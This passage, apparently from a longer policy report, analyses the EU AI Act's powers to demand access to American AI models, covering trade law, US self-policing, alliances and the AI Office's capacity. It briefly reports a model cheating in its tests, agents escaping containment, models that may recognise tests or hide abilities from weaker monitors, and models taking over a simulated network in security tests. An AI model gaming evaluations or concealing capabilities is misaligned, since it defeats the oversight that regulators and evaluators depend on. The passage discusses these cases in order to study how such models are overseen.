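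Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a government that has opened a sector to foreign companies can breach its commitments even if it applies the same rules to everyone, when those rules shift the conditions of competition in favour of its own companies. The US would therefore have to show that the AI Act gives European developers an advantage over American ones. That would be difficult, because a European developer that caught up with OpenAI would have the same duties.

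The discrimination argument is stronger against the Digital Markets Act than against the AI Act. CCIA says five of the six companies designated under the Digital Markets Act are American, and so are 21 of the 22 services it affects. By Nagrath's own figures, five of the 12 developers above the AI Act's threshold are not American. Those five carry little of the burden because few Europeans use their models. A regulator that wants to protect Europeans has to concentrate on the models they use, and most of those are American.

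The argument could become stronger if the AI Office used its discretion badly. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies it is publicly known to have questioned about containment breaches. That is easy to justify, since their models caused the known incidents. But if the AI Office spent years demanding access to American models and never examined one from Mistral or DeepSeek, it could hardly rely on the law's neutral wording. Evaluating a Mistral model early would give it a much better answer to the argument.

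### Whether the rules help China

Nagrath also argues that the AI Act weakens the United States in its competition with China, because Chinese developers sell so little in Europe that they avoid most of the cost. Their chatbots receive 0.03% of European traffic. Among German companies that use AI, 2% rely on DeepSeek, 1% on Alibaba's Qwen, and more than 76% on American models. While American companies pay for compliance and fines, Chinese ones can spend the money on research, or on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Nagrath adds that fear of large fines may discourage American companies from pioneering new technology.

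The compliance costs look small next to the companies' budgets. ICLE estimates that the AI Act and several other EU laws each cost, or will cost, major American technology companies more than $100 million a year. It is unclear whether that figure is for each company or for all of them combined. But even if Microsoft alone paid $100 million, that would be about 0.04% of its revenue, and $1 billion would still be under 0.4%. The leading American AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure.

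A fine of 3% would hurt much more. But a company can avoid a fine for refusing access by granting it, so this part of the argument depends on how much harm the access itself does. Nagrath argues from costs and fines and does not address that harm.

The comparison with China also leaves out what American companies earn in Europe. CCIA puts US exports of digitally enabled services to the euro area at about $200 billion in 2024. Only part of that comes from AI, but American developers have a large European business and Chinese developers have almost none. A Chinese company that stays out of Europe saves the cost of compliance but gives up European customers, and if it won those customers it would have the same duties as an American one.

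The security version of the argument is more convincing, because China would gain far more from stealing an American model's weights than from American companies' spending on compliance. But it is an argument against sending copies of the weights to Europe, not against testing the model on the provider's servers.

The US government has itself accepted high costs to its AI companies for what it considered security reasons. Its June export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for customers everywhere for more than two weeks. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, calls it self-destructive for a government to order its most profitable companies to shut off their services.

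### Whether demanding source code is a trade barrier

Software companies have long opposed government demands to see their source code before they can sell a product. ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, says that such policies create "an untenable risk of theft and piracy". In January 2026, as part of USTR's annual review of intellectual property, known as Special 301, CCIA (2026) told USTR that foreign regulation had become a "systemic effort to target U.S. technology leadership" and a threat to American AI exports. USTR put the EU on that review's watch list in 2026, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Special 301 Report* (2026) gives EU pharmaceutical law as part of the reason and does not mention AI in explaining the listing.

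The US has written the industry's objection into treaties with some of its trading partners. One example is the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020. Article 19.16 bars each government from requiring access to source code owned by someone from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. But the article's second paragraph lets regulators and courts demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as they protect it against unauthorised disclosure.

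If this clause bound the EU and the Commission demanded the source code of Fernhill's filters after the hospital attack, Fernhill would struggle to call the demand a condition of sale, because it did not have to show anyone its code before it started selling in Europe. It would have a better case if it refused and the Commission then asked it to withdraw the model. Even then, the exception would probably protect the Commission, which would be a regulator examining a specific model, with a duty under Article 78 to keep the code confidential. The clause would help Fernhill even less against a demand for weights, because weights are numbers and so are probably neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in it.

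The EU appears to have no binding source-code clause with the United States. ITIF notes that the negotiations on a transatlantic trade agreement and the later Trade and Technology Council both failed. By April 2026, the US had signed its new reciprocal trade agreements with nine partners but had only announced a framework for one with the EU, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of reciprocal trade agreements examined in annual trade barrier report* (2026).

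The EU has accepted such clauses in agreements with other partners, and some of them are stricter than the American one.

| Agreement | What it bans | When an authority can still demand source code |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Requiring access as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | For a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
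| EU–UK trade agreement, Article 207 | Requiring access at all | For court orders, competition cases, and rules on the public safety of users online |
| EU–Japan trade agreement, Article 8.73 | Requiring access at all | For competition cases and the protection of intellectual property |

The two EU agreements also have general exceptions for purposes such as public security, which the Commission could try to use. Still, a Japanese developer would have a better treaty argument against a demand for source code than OpenAI has.

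Commitments of this kind in a digital trade agreement have already led to narrower source-code access in the draft AI Act, according to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*. The evidence comes from internal Commission documents that Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained through a freedom of information request. They include several requests from the Commission's trade department to the department drafting the Act.

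The final Act restricts access to the source code of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 74(13), national authorities can see it only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after they have exhausted tests and documents or found them insufficient. This is close to the last-resort rule that CCIA Europe wanted for general-purpose models. Article 92, which covers access to those models, has no such rule for source code. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models.

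A provider could argue that source code is just as sensitive in a general-purpose model, so proportionality requires similar restraint. The Commission would reply that lawmakers knew how to write such a condition and left it out of Article 92. That reply is probably enough to defend the power itself, but the comparison could still help a provider if the Commission demanded source code before trying milder measures.

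The US has not always supported these clauses either. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its backing for a source-code rule in e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization, because it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

The EU can also point out that the power covers only companies that choose to enter its market, and that American regulators make comparable demands. Under a 2020 US law, a Chinese company can be removed from American stock exchanges if US inspectors cannot examine its auditor's files, even when the files are in China. China resisted these inspections for years and allowed them in 2022. A company like Fernhill, with €8 billion of European sales, may feel it has little choice, but so may a Chinese company that needs American investors. The EU's argument is weaker for a model in closed testing, which its developer has not yet chosen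 to sell in Europe.

The US could retaliate even if its legal arguments were weak. Under Section 301, USTR decides for itself whether a foreign practice is unreasonable, and a practice can be unreasonable without breaking any treaty. The administration has had more reason to use Section 301 since 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. In May, the EU provisionally agreed to legislation removing import duties on American goods. USTR welcomed this but said that Brussels also had to address non-tariff barriers and regulation, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). A dispute over access to an American model could easily become part of these negotiations, and the Commission would then have to weigh access against tariffs on European cars or steel.

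### The American alternative of self-policing

The Trump administration has chosen a very different way to supervise the same companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls were effective, and create a board committee to study the resulting reports. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

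Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) and prevent it from hacking. The White House announced no way to enforce the promises, which Trump called "morally binding". He also said that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted the accord with the fines that the same companies face in the EU.

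| | The American accord | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the company | An auditor working with the company | The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission |
| Who receives the results | A committee of the company's board | The Commission |
| What happens if the company refuses | The White House has announced no penalty | The Commission can impose a fine |

At the press briefing after the meeting, Trump came close to arguing against powers like Article 92. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said, because they are so complex. Outsiders do struggle to evaluate an advanced model, even with the developer's help. But the auditors in Trump's own accord and the US government's evaluators will face the same difficulty. That complexity is a reason to give evaluators more time and better access.

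Events that week offered evidence for both sides of the argument about self-policing. The day before the signing, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, without an order from any regulator. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company had ignored them. Duball adds that executives had called for faster testing, which lacked appropriate security checks. Internal controls are only useful if managers act on their warnings, and an outside regulator with access to the model could at least notice when managers did not.

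Rugaber and colleagues report that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. They also note that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them.

The accord could make the AI Office's work easier. If an auditor finds that a company's controls have failed to contain its agents, the auditor will presumably write a report. The AI Office could probably request that report under Article 91, even though the accord is voluntary. Companies may respond by asking their auditors to put less in writing.

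### Europe's resistance to the US-led alliance

European governments also object to American plans for AI. In 2026 much of this dispute was about Pax Silica, an alliance the State Department created to secure AI supply chains, including those for chips and critical minerals. The EU joined in late June, about two weeks after the export order against Anthropic's models. According to Reiners, France had held up the decision until it received informal guarantees that members would not have to copy US chip export controls.

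Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign for the EU. He mainly asked for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models, and Reiners says he returned "empty-handed". Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, later dismissed Europe's wish for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. Reiners thinks the US should guarantee access, because fear of a sudden cut-off encourages Europeans to look for other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

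The Pax Silica alliance had 24 member countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, when Bean described it in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean mentions criticism that it was non-binding and too focused on the United States. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the State Department warned 35 partner countries, in a leaked letter, that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives.

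In November, the US wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries complained about vague definitions, a clash over the word "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The clash over terminology may be partly due to Trump, who insists on calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The concern about regulatory autonomy matters more for the AI Act. EU countries presumably feared that economic security promises could later limit how they regulate American technology, although neither side is known to have raised Article 92.

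Officials from ten countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration in mid-November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The list of signatories in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) includes neither the EU nor any of its member states. The declaration sets up five working groups on protecting sensitive technology and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

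Staying out therefore does the EU little harm for now. That could change if the US began reserving its most advanced models for signatories. Signing might not have helped, though, since the EU joined the original alliance in June and still received no promise of access.

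## What a regulator without a frontier industry can obtain and understand

When the EU joined Pax Silica, it asked for guaranteed access to American models but did not get it. It had few comparable models to offer in return. This lack of models also makes the AI Office's work harder, because most of the people who know how to build and test the most advanced models work for companies in the United States or China. The AI Office may therefore struggle to use the access it has the power to demand.

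### How far Europe is behind

American organisations released 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese organisations released 30 and European organisations released two, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. One of the European models was French and the other British, so the EU produced only one. OpenAI alone released 19. The figures come from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models for their technical advances, historical significance or citations. Another method might count more European models, but would hardly close the gap.

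Mistral has since released a much stronger model, Mistral Large 4. The company trained it from scratch in about two months, on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives Mistral Large 4 a score of 26 on its Intelligence Index, up from 5 for the older Mistral Medium 3.5 (*Mistral*, Artificial Analysis, 2026). The index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The leading American and Chinese models score much higher than Mistral Large 4.

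| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, United States | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, United States | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, United States | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 |

The top score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which dates the model's release to November 2026. The American and Chinese scores below it are from October. Artificial Analysis has since updated the index slightly, so differences of a point or two mean little. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 36 in October.

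*Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) called Mistral Large 4 the strongest open-weight model from outside China, though Amazon has since released a competitor, Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, while Ergo was 177 days behind. Mistral's delay must be longer than Kimi's, since Mistral Large 4 scores much lower.

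Europe also has little of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, while Germany and France played a marginal role. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, assumes that Europe's current share is roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. This assumption is consistent with Epoch AI's figures.

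Several plans aim to raise this share. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a strategy by the economist Philippe Aghion, the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. The Commission has proposed a law to address the EU's lack of capacity, according to *Cloud and AI development act* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

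The AI Office needs only a tiny fraction of this computing power, because testing a model takes far less than training one. The shortage affects it mainly by limiting the supply of experienced engineers. Engineers learn how the largest models behave by training and running them, and few European employers can offer that work. They can't learn it from publications either. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their largest models.

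### The AI Office's staff and money

The AI Office had more than 140 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, takes these figures from Virkkunen's written reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen said most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web counted slightly fewer safety staff in late July, 36, but the AI Office was then adding 38 people and had a new lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

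Epoch AI estimates that 12 developers have trained models above the compute threshold, so the unit has three or four people for each. The same people have to read safety reports, follow up on incidents and study the answers to information requests. Christoph considers the AI Office significantly under-resourced. He contrasts it with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, which had a larger staff and years of experience from competition cases.

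Christoph also cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Starting from 40, the AI Office would have to grow by about 30 people a year. AI companies also want to hire many of the same people, probably at much higher salaries.

Contractors can fill some of the gap, but the budget for them is modest. The Commission's 2025 call for tenders for technical assistance on AI safety was worth about €9 million across six lots. It covered the kind of work the FAR.AI consortium now does on chemical and biological threats. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models, so more money would not immediately buy more evaluations.

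In *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the Brussels think tank CEPS says the AI Office should be able to test models' hacking abilities itself. That seems a sensible place to start, because cybersecurity is what the Office's staff already know best. Even if contractors run most tests, the Office needs enough experts of its own to choose the tests and notice contractors' mistakes.

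### Which kinds of access the AI Office can use

The AI Office can probably afford to run tests through an API. Artificial Analysis spent an average of $26.54 per task to test Claude Fable 5.2, the most expensive of the 73 models it ranks by cost. At that price per task, running the 200 hacking tasks from the Fernhill case five times each would cost about $27,000.

Understanding the results is harder. Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens, or pieces of text, while Artificial Analysis was testing it. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so that is more than 200 million words. One person reading 15,000 words an hour for 1,600 hours a year would need over eight years to finish. Yet evaluators can't rely on the scores alone, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in its tests.

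Evaluators will therefore need another AI model to search the transcripts. If the AI Office used an American company's model through an API, it would be sending confidential test results to the provider of the model being tested or to one of that provider's competitors. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model such as Mistral Large 4 on its own servers. But a weaker model may miss what a stronger one is doing, especially if the stronger one is trying to hide it.

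Deeper access requires rarer skills. These are rough judgements based on what is known about the AI Office's staff and contracts.

| Access | What evaluators mainly need | Can the AI Office use it? |
|---|---|---|
| API, with or without filters | Good test tasks and careful reading of transcripts | Yes, with help from contractors |
| Source code and servers | Software and security engineers | Yes, for narrow questions, such as whether a filter works |
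| Fine-tuning | Engineers who have trained large models | Probably, with outside experts |
| Activations | Researchers who study the inside of models | Only occasionally, and mostly through outside experts |

The staff's cybersecurity background helps with some of the AI Office's most urgent questions. A security engineer can judge whether a company's test environment could have contained its agents, or whether thieves could reach its models' weights, without knowing how to interpret a model's activations. The AI Office would find it much harder to tell whether training had given a model unwanted goals. Even companies that specialise in such research don't fully understand their own models, so more staff would reduce this problem but not solve it.

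A copy of the weights would be the hardest kind of access to justify, because the AI Office would have to protect the copy and find people able to study it. If the Office studies the model on the provider's computers instead, it can use the provider's chips and tools and ask the provider's engineers for help.

### Practising on a European model

The AI Office can practise on Mistral Large 4, because Mistral has published the weights. Evaluators can download them, fine-tune the model and study its activations without an access decision. Maier puts the model's size at about 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up roughly a terabyte, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight current Nvidia AI chips. Fine-tuning needs more hardware, but far fewer chips than the 4,000 Mistral used for training.

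Mistral Large 4 is probably large enough to count as a model with systemic risk. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, which is less than half its rated speed, 4,000 chips would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in two months. That is twice the Act's threshold, although the true figure depends on how efficiently Mistral used its chips. The AI Office could therefore fully evaluate the model and show American companies that it applies the rules to European ones too.

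Evaluators could learn the methods by practising on Mistral's model, but this would not fully prepare them for a much more capable model, which may recognise tests or conceal its abilities in ways that Mistral's cannot.

The AI Office also has to work quickly. Raschka dates Claude Fable 5's arrival at the frontier to 9 June and Fable 5.1's to 1 September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. In Fernhill's case, the procedure took four months before testing began. A company releasing models at Anthropic's pace would have replaced its model at least once by then. Results from testing the old model might still apply to the new one if both came from the same pre-training run, but evaluators would need to check.

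Speed also matters because defenders need time to prepare. CEPS argues that they can use the months between the release of a dangerous closed model and the arrival of an open equivalent. If the best open models are only about three months behind, the AI Office can learn from tests of a closed American model what anyone may soon be able to download, but results that arrive a year later are worth much less.

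### Market entry in place of reciprocity

Two governments with leading AI companies could let each other's evaluators test those companies' models. The EU has little to offer in such an exchange. The US government can already download Mistral Large 4, and it has stronger American models to study. Mistral keeps one version with reduced moderation for vetted partners, but that version belongs to Mistral, and the US government would gain little from it that it can't get at home.

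The EU offers companies entry to its market instead. This can work well because the company that wants to sell in Europe is also the one that has to give access to its model. By the earlier estimate, Fernhill would lose more by leaving the EU than by paying the maximum fine every year, so it has a strong reason to give access. The Commission does not need the US government's agreement, as long as US law allows the company to comply.

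But market entry gives the EU no power over a model that its developer keeps out of Europe. If a company sold only its older models there, the AI Office would know more about those than about the newer model that attackers might use next. The EU had this problem when it wanted access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not put on general sale.

The US government also gets nothing in return for letting American companies open their models to the Commission. It benefits indirectly, through taxes and exports, from what those companies earn in Europe, but they earn that money whether or not it consents. The US can therefore block an evaluation without losing European sales, unless the Commission responds by restricting the model.

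European governments have tried to negotiate access directly with the US. Reiners reports that the two sides discussed a "trusted partner" scheme at the G7 summit in June 2026. He writes that US controls on advanced models have only tightened since then, although the Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic's models two weeks after the summit. He adds that the EU and Canada want to work together to strengthen their bargaining position. Together they would be a larger market but still wouldn't have a model that matches the best American ones.

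Companies that enter the EU market also have to accept the EU's rules on data, competition and online content. The proposed cloud law would add more conditions, and the European Parliamentary Research Service reports that some stakeholders, most of them from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Every new condition makes entry a little less attractive, and the Commission has to take that into account when it demands access to models.

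The AI Office can easily examine an open-weight model, but it has little power to stop people from using one that turns out to be dangerous. CEPS notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model's weights. CEPS therefore proposes obligations for platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub.

The American AI industry can't do without one European product, the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes to print the most advanced chips. Europe 2031 calculates that if half of these machines' capacity went into AI chips, they could in theory produce enough for 390–430 gigawatts of AI computing between 2026 and 2031. The EU could try to trade a reliable supply of machines for reliable access to models. But threatening to cut off the supply over a single evaluation would be reckless, because it would hurt ASML and its customers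 far more than the model provider, and the machines contain American parts.

The AI Office could more realistically offer useful findings. If it discovered a way around an American model's safeguards, the US government and the company would want to know. The Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable agreement. But the AI Office would have something to offer only if it found things that American evaluators had missed.

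### What the UK obtains by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute shows how much access a government can gain by producing useful findings. Stanford HAI counts just one notable British model in 2025, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Yet the institute, which the government founded in 2023, regularly tests the best American models. It relies on agreements with the companies because it has no legal power to demand access.

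The access can go well beyond an ordinary API. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied versions of its models with some protections removed and let the testers read the chain of thought of the model that monitors for misuse. In return, OpenAI got expert testing that produced more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes.

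The institute's tests of two newer OpenAI models show what such an arrangement can produce. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests in which the models tried to break into a simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and planted no deliberate way in. With their safeguards off, both models took over the network without human help in every completed run, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

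Nobody was defending the network in the test, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, so a real attack would probably be harder. Evaluators still learned far more than they could have from an ordinary account, where the models' safeguards would presumably have blocked many of the requests. CEPS mentions a similar earlier finding, that Claude Mythos Preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time.

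The AI Office can use these results too, since the institute publishes them. A finding that a model can take over a hardened network for $168 would be a good reason to investigate systemic risk under Article 92(1)(b). The AI Office could then focus on what the British test did not cover, such as whether the safeguards on the European version hold.

The UK also depends on the companies' goodwill. It reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1, and it had no legal power to demand it. It cannot fine a company for supplying a misleading version of its model, or order a company to fix a weakness.

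But a company may be more open with the institute than with the AI Office. It risks embarrassment if the institute finds a serious flaw, but the AI Office could use the same flaw as evidence in a case for a fine. Fernhill's lawyers would probably advise its engineers to volunteer less information to the AI Office than to the institute. The AI Office could reduce this problem by keeping voluntary tests separate from enforcement, but it could hardly promise to ignore a breach it discovered.

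The institute had other advantages, including an early start and Britain's close security ties with the United States. But part of its success came from skill, which the EU can acquire without first building a rival to OpenAI. Hiring good evaluators would make the AI Office better at using compulsory access and give companies a reason to offer more than the law requires.

### Whether the EU wants access in order to catch up

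An American company might suspect that Europe wants to inspect its models to copy them. The EU's institutions give some grounds for this, because the AI Office supervises models and can demand the weights of Mistral's competitors, but also supports the European AI industry to which Mistral belongs. Virkkunen oversees the office as executive vice-president for technological sovereignty.

The Act lets the AI Office use this access only to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, and the access decision must state its purpose. The rules on secrecy and deletion also apply, so an official who passed Fernhill's source code to Mistral would be breaking the law. Fernhill could sue the EU for damages, but it would struggle to prove a subtler leak, such as an outside expert joining a competitor and remembering a clever training method.

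How much a competitor could gain depends on the type of access. API tests reveal little about how the company built its model. The weights would give a competitor a finished model, and the training code could help it build the next one. A competitor would probably also learn more about how the model was built from the provider's technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, than from most tests of the model.

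The AI Office's known questions are about security, outside evaluators, monitoring and escaped models. They do not look like an attempt to catch up, because a competitor would care much more about how the companies choose their training data and use their chips so efficiently.

European developers can also get technology more easily by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro and building on it under its licence, which lets them start about three months behind the best closed models. They mainly lack computing power and money, which they can't get from a regulator's files. The suspicion is therefore a weak explanation for Article 92, but it is a reasonable warning to providers about particular demands, especially a demand for training code when the Commission's stated concern is a faulty filter.

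### Whether less trusted governments would demand the same

BSA argues that forcing companies to give regulators access to their weights sets a precedent for governments with weaker security, less respect for the rule of law or hostile aims. Such a government could copy the wording of Article 92 and the list in the Implementing Regulation, then accuse any company that refused of double standards. A company that had already sent its weights to Brussels could no longer say that it never lets them leave its servers.

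Another government could copy the law without gaining the EU's bargaining power. Suppose a country that accounts for 1% of Fernhill's sales, or €400 million a year, demands the company's model weights. At the same 25% profit margin, Fernhill would lose €100 million a year in profit by leaving, and would probably leave. A large and growing market such as India would be harder to give up.

Governments also make such demands without using Article 92 as a precedent. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments. In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models by private letter.

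The better argument for the EU's approach is that governments will want to examine powerful models anyway, so an example of how to do it lawfully is useful. The Commission has to give reasons for its demand, protect what it receives and defend its decision in court if the provider sues. Fernhill could insist on the same conditions elsewhere. A government without independent courts could not meet them, so Fernhill would have a principled reason to refuse.

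Christoph describes another way the EU's work could spread. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that develops shared methods for evaluating advanced AI. If other regulators can use the AI Office's results, companies might face fewer separate demands. A regulator in Seoul, for instance, might accept a European test of a model's safeguards instead of asking for its own.

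The Commission does not currently have to publish its access decisions, so outsiders could see little of the EU's restraint in practice. Other governments can read the long list of what the Commission may demand, but they might never learn that it had settled for API access. The Commission could publish a short summary of each decision, leaving out trade secrets but stating the purpose, the depth of access and where the weights stayed.

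BSA's warning is specifically about weights. If the Commission studied weights only on the provider's computers, other governments would have no European example to cite when demanding a copy. Taking a copy without explaining why on-site tests were inadequate would set the precedent that BSA fears.
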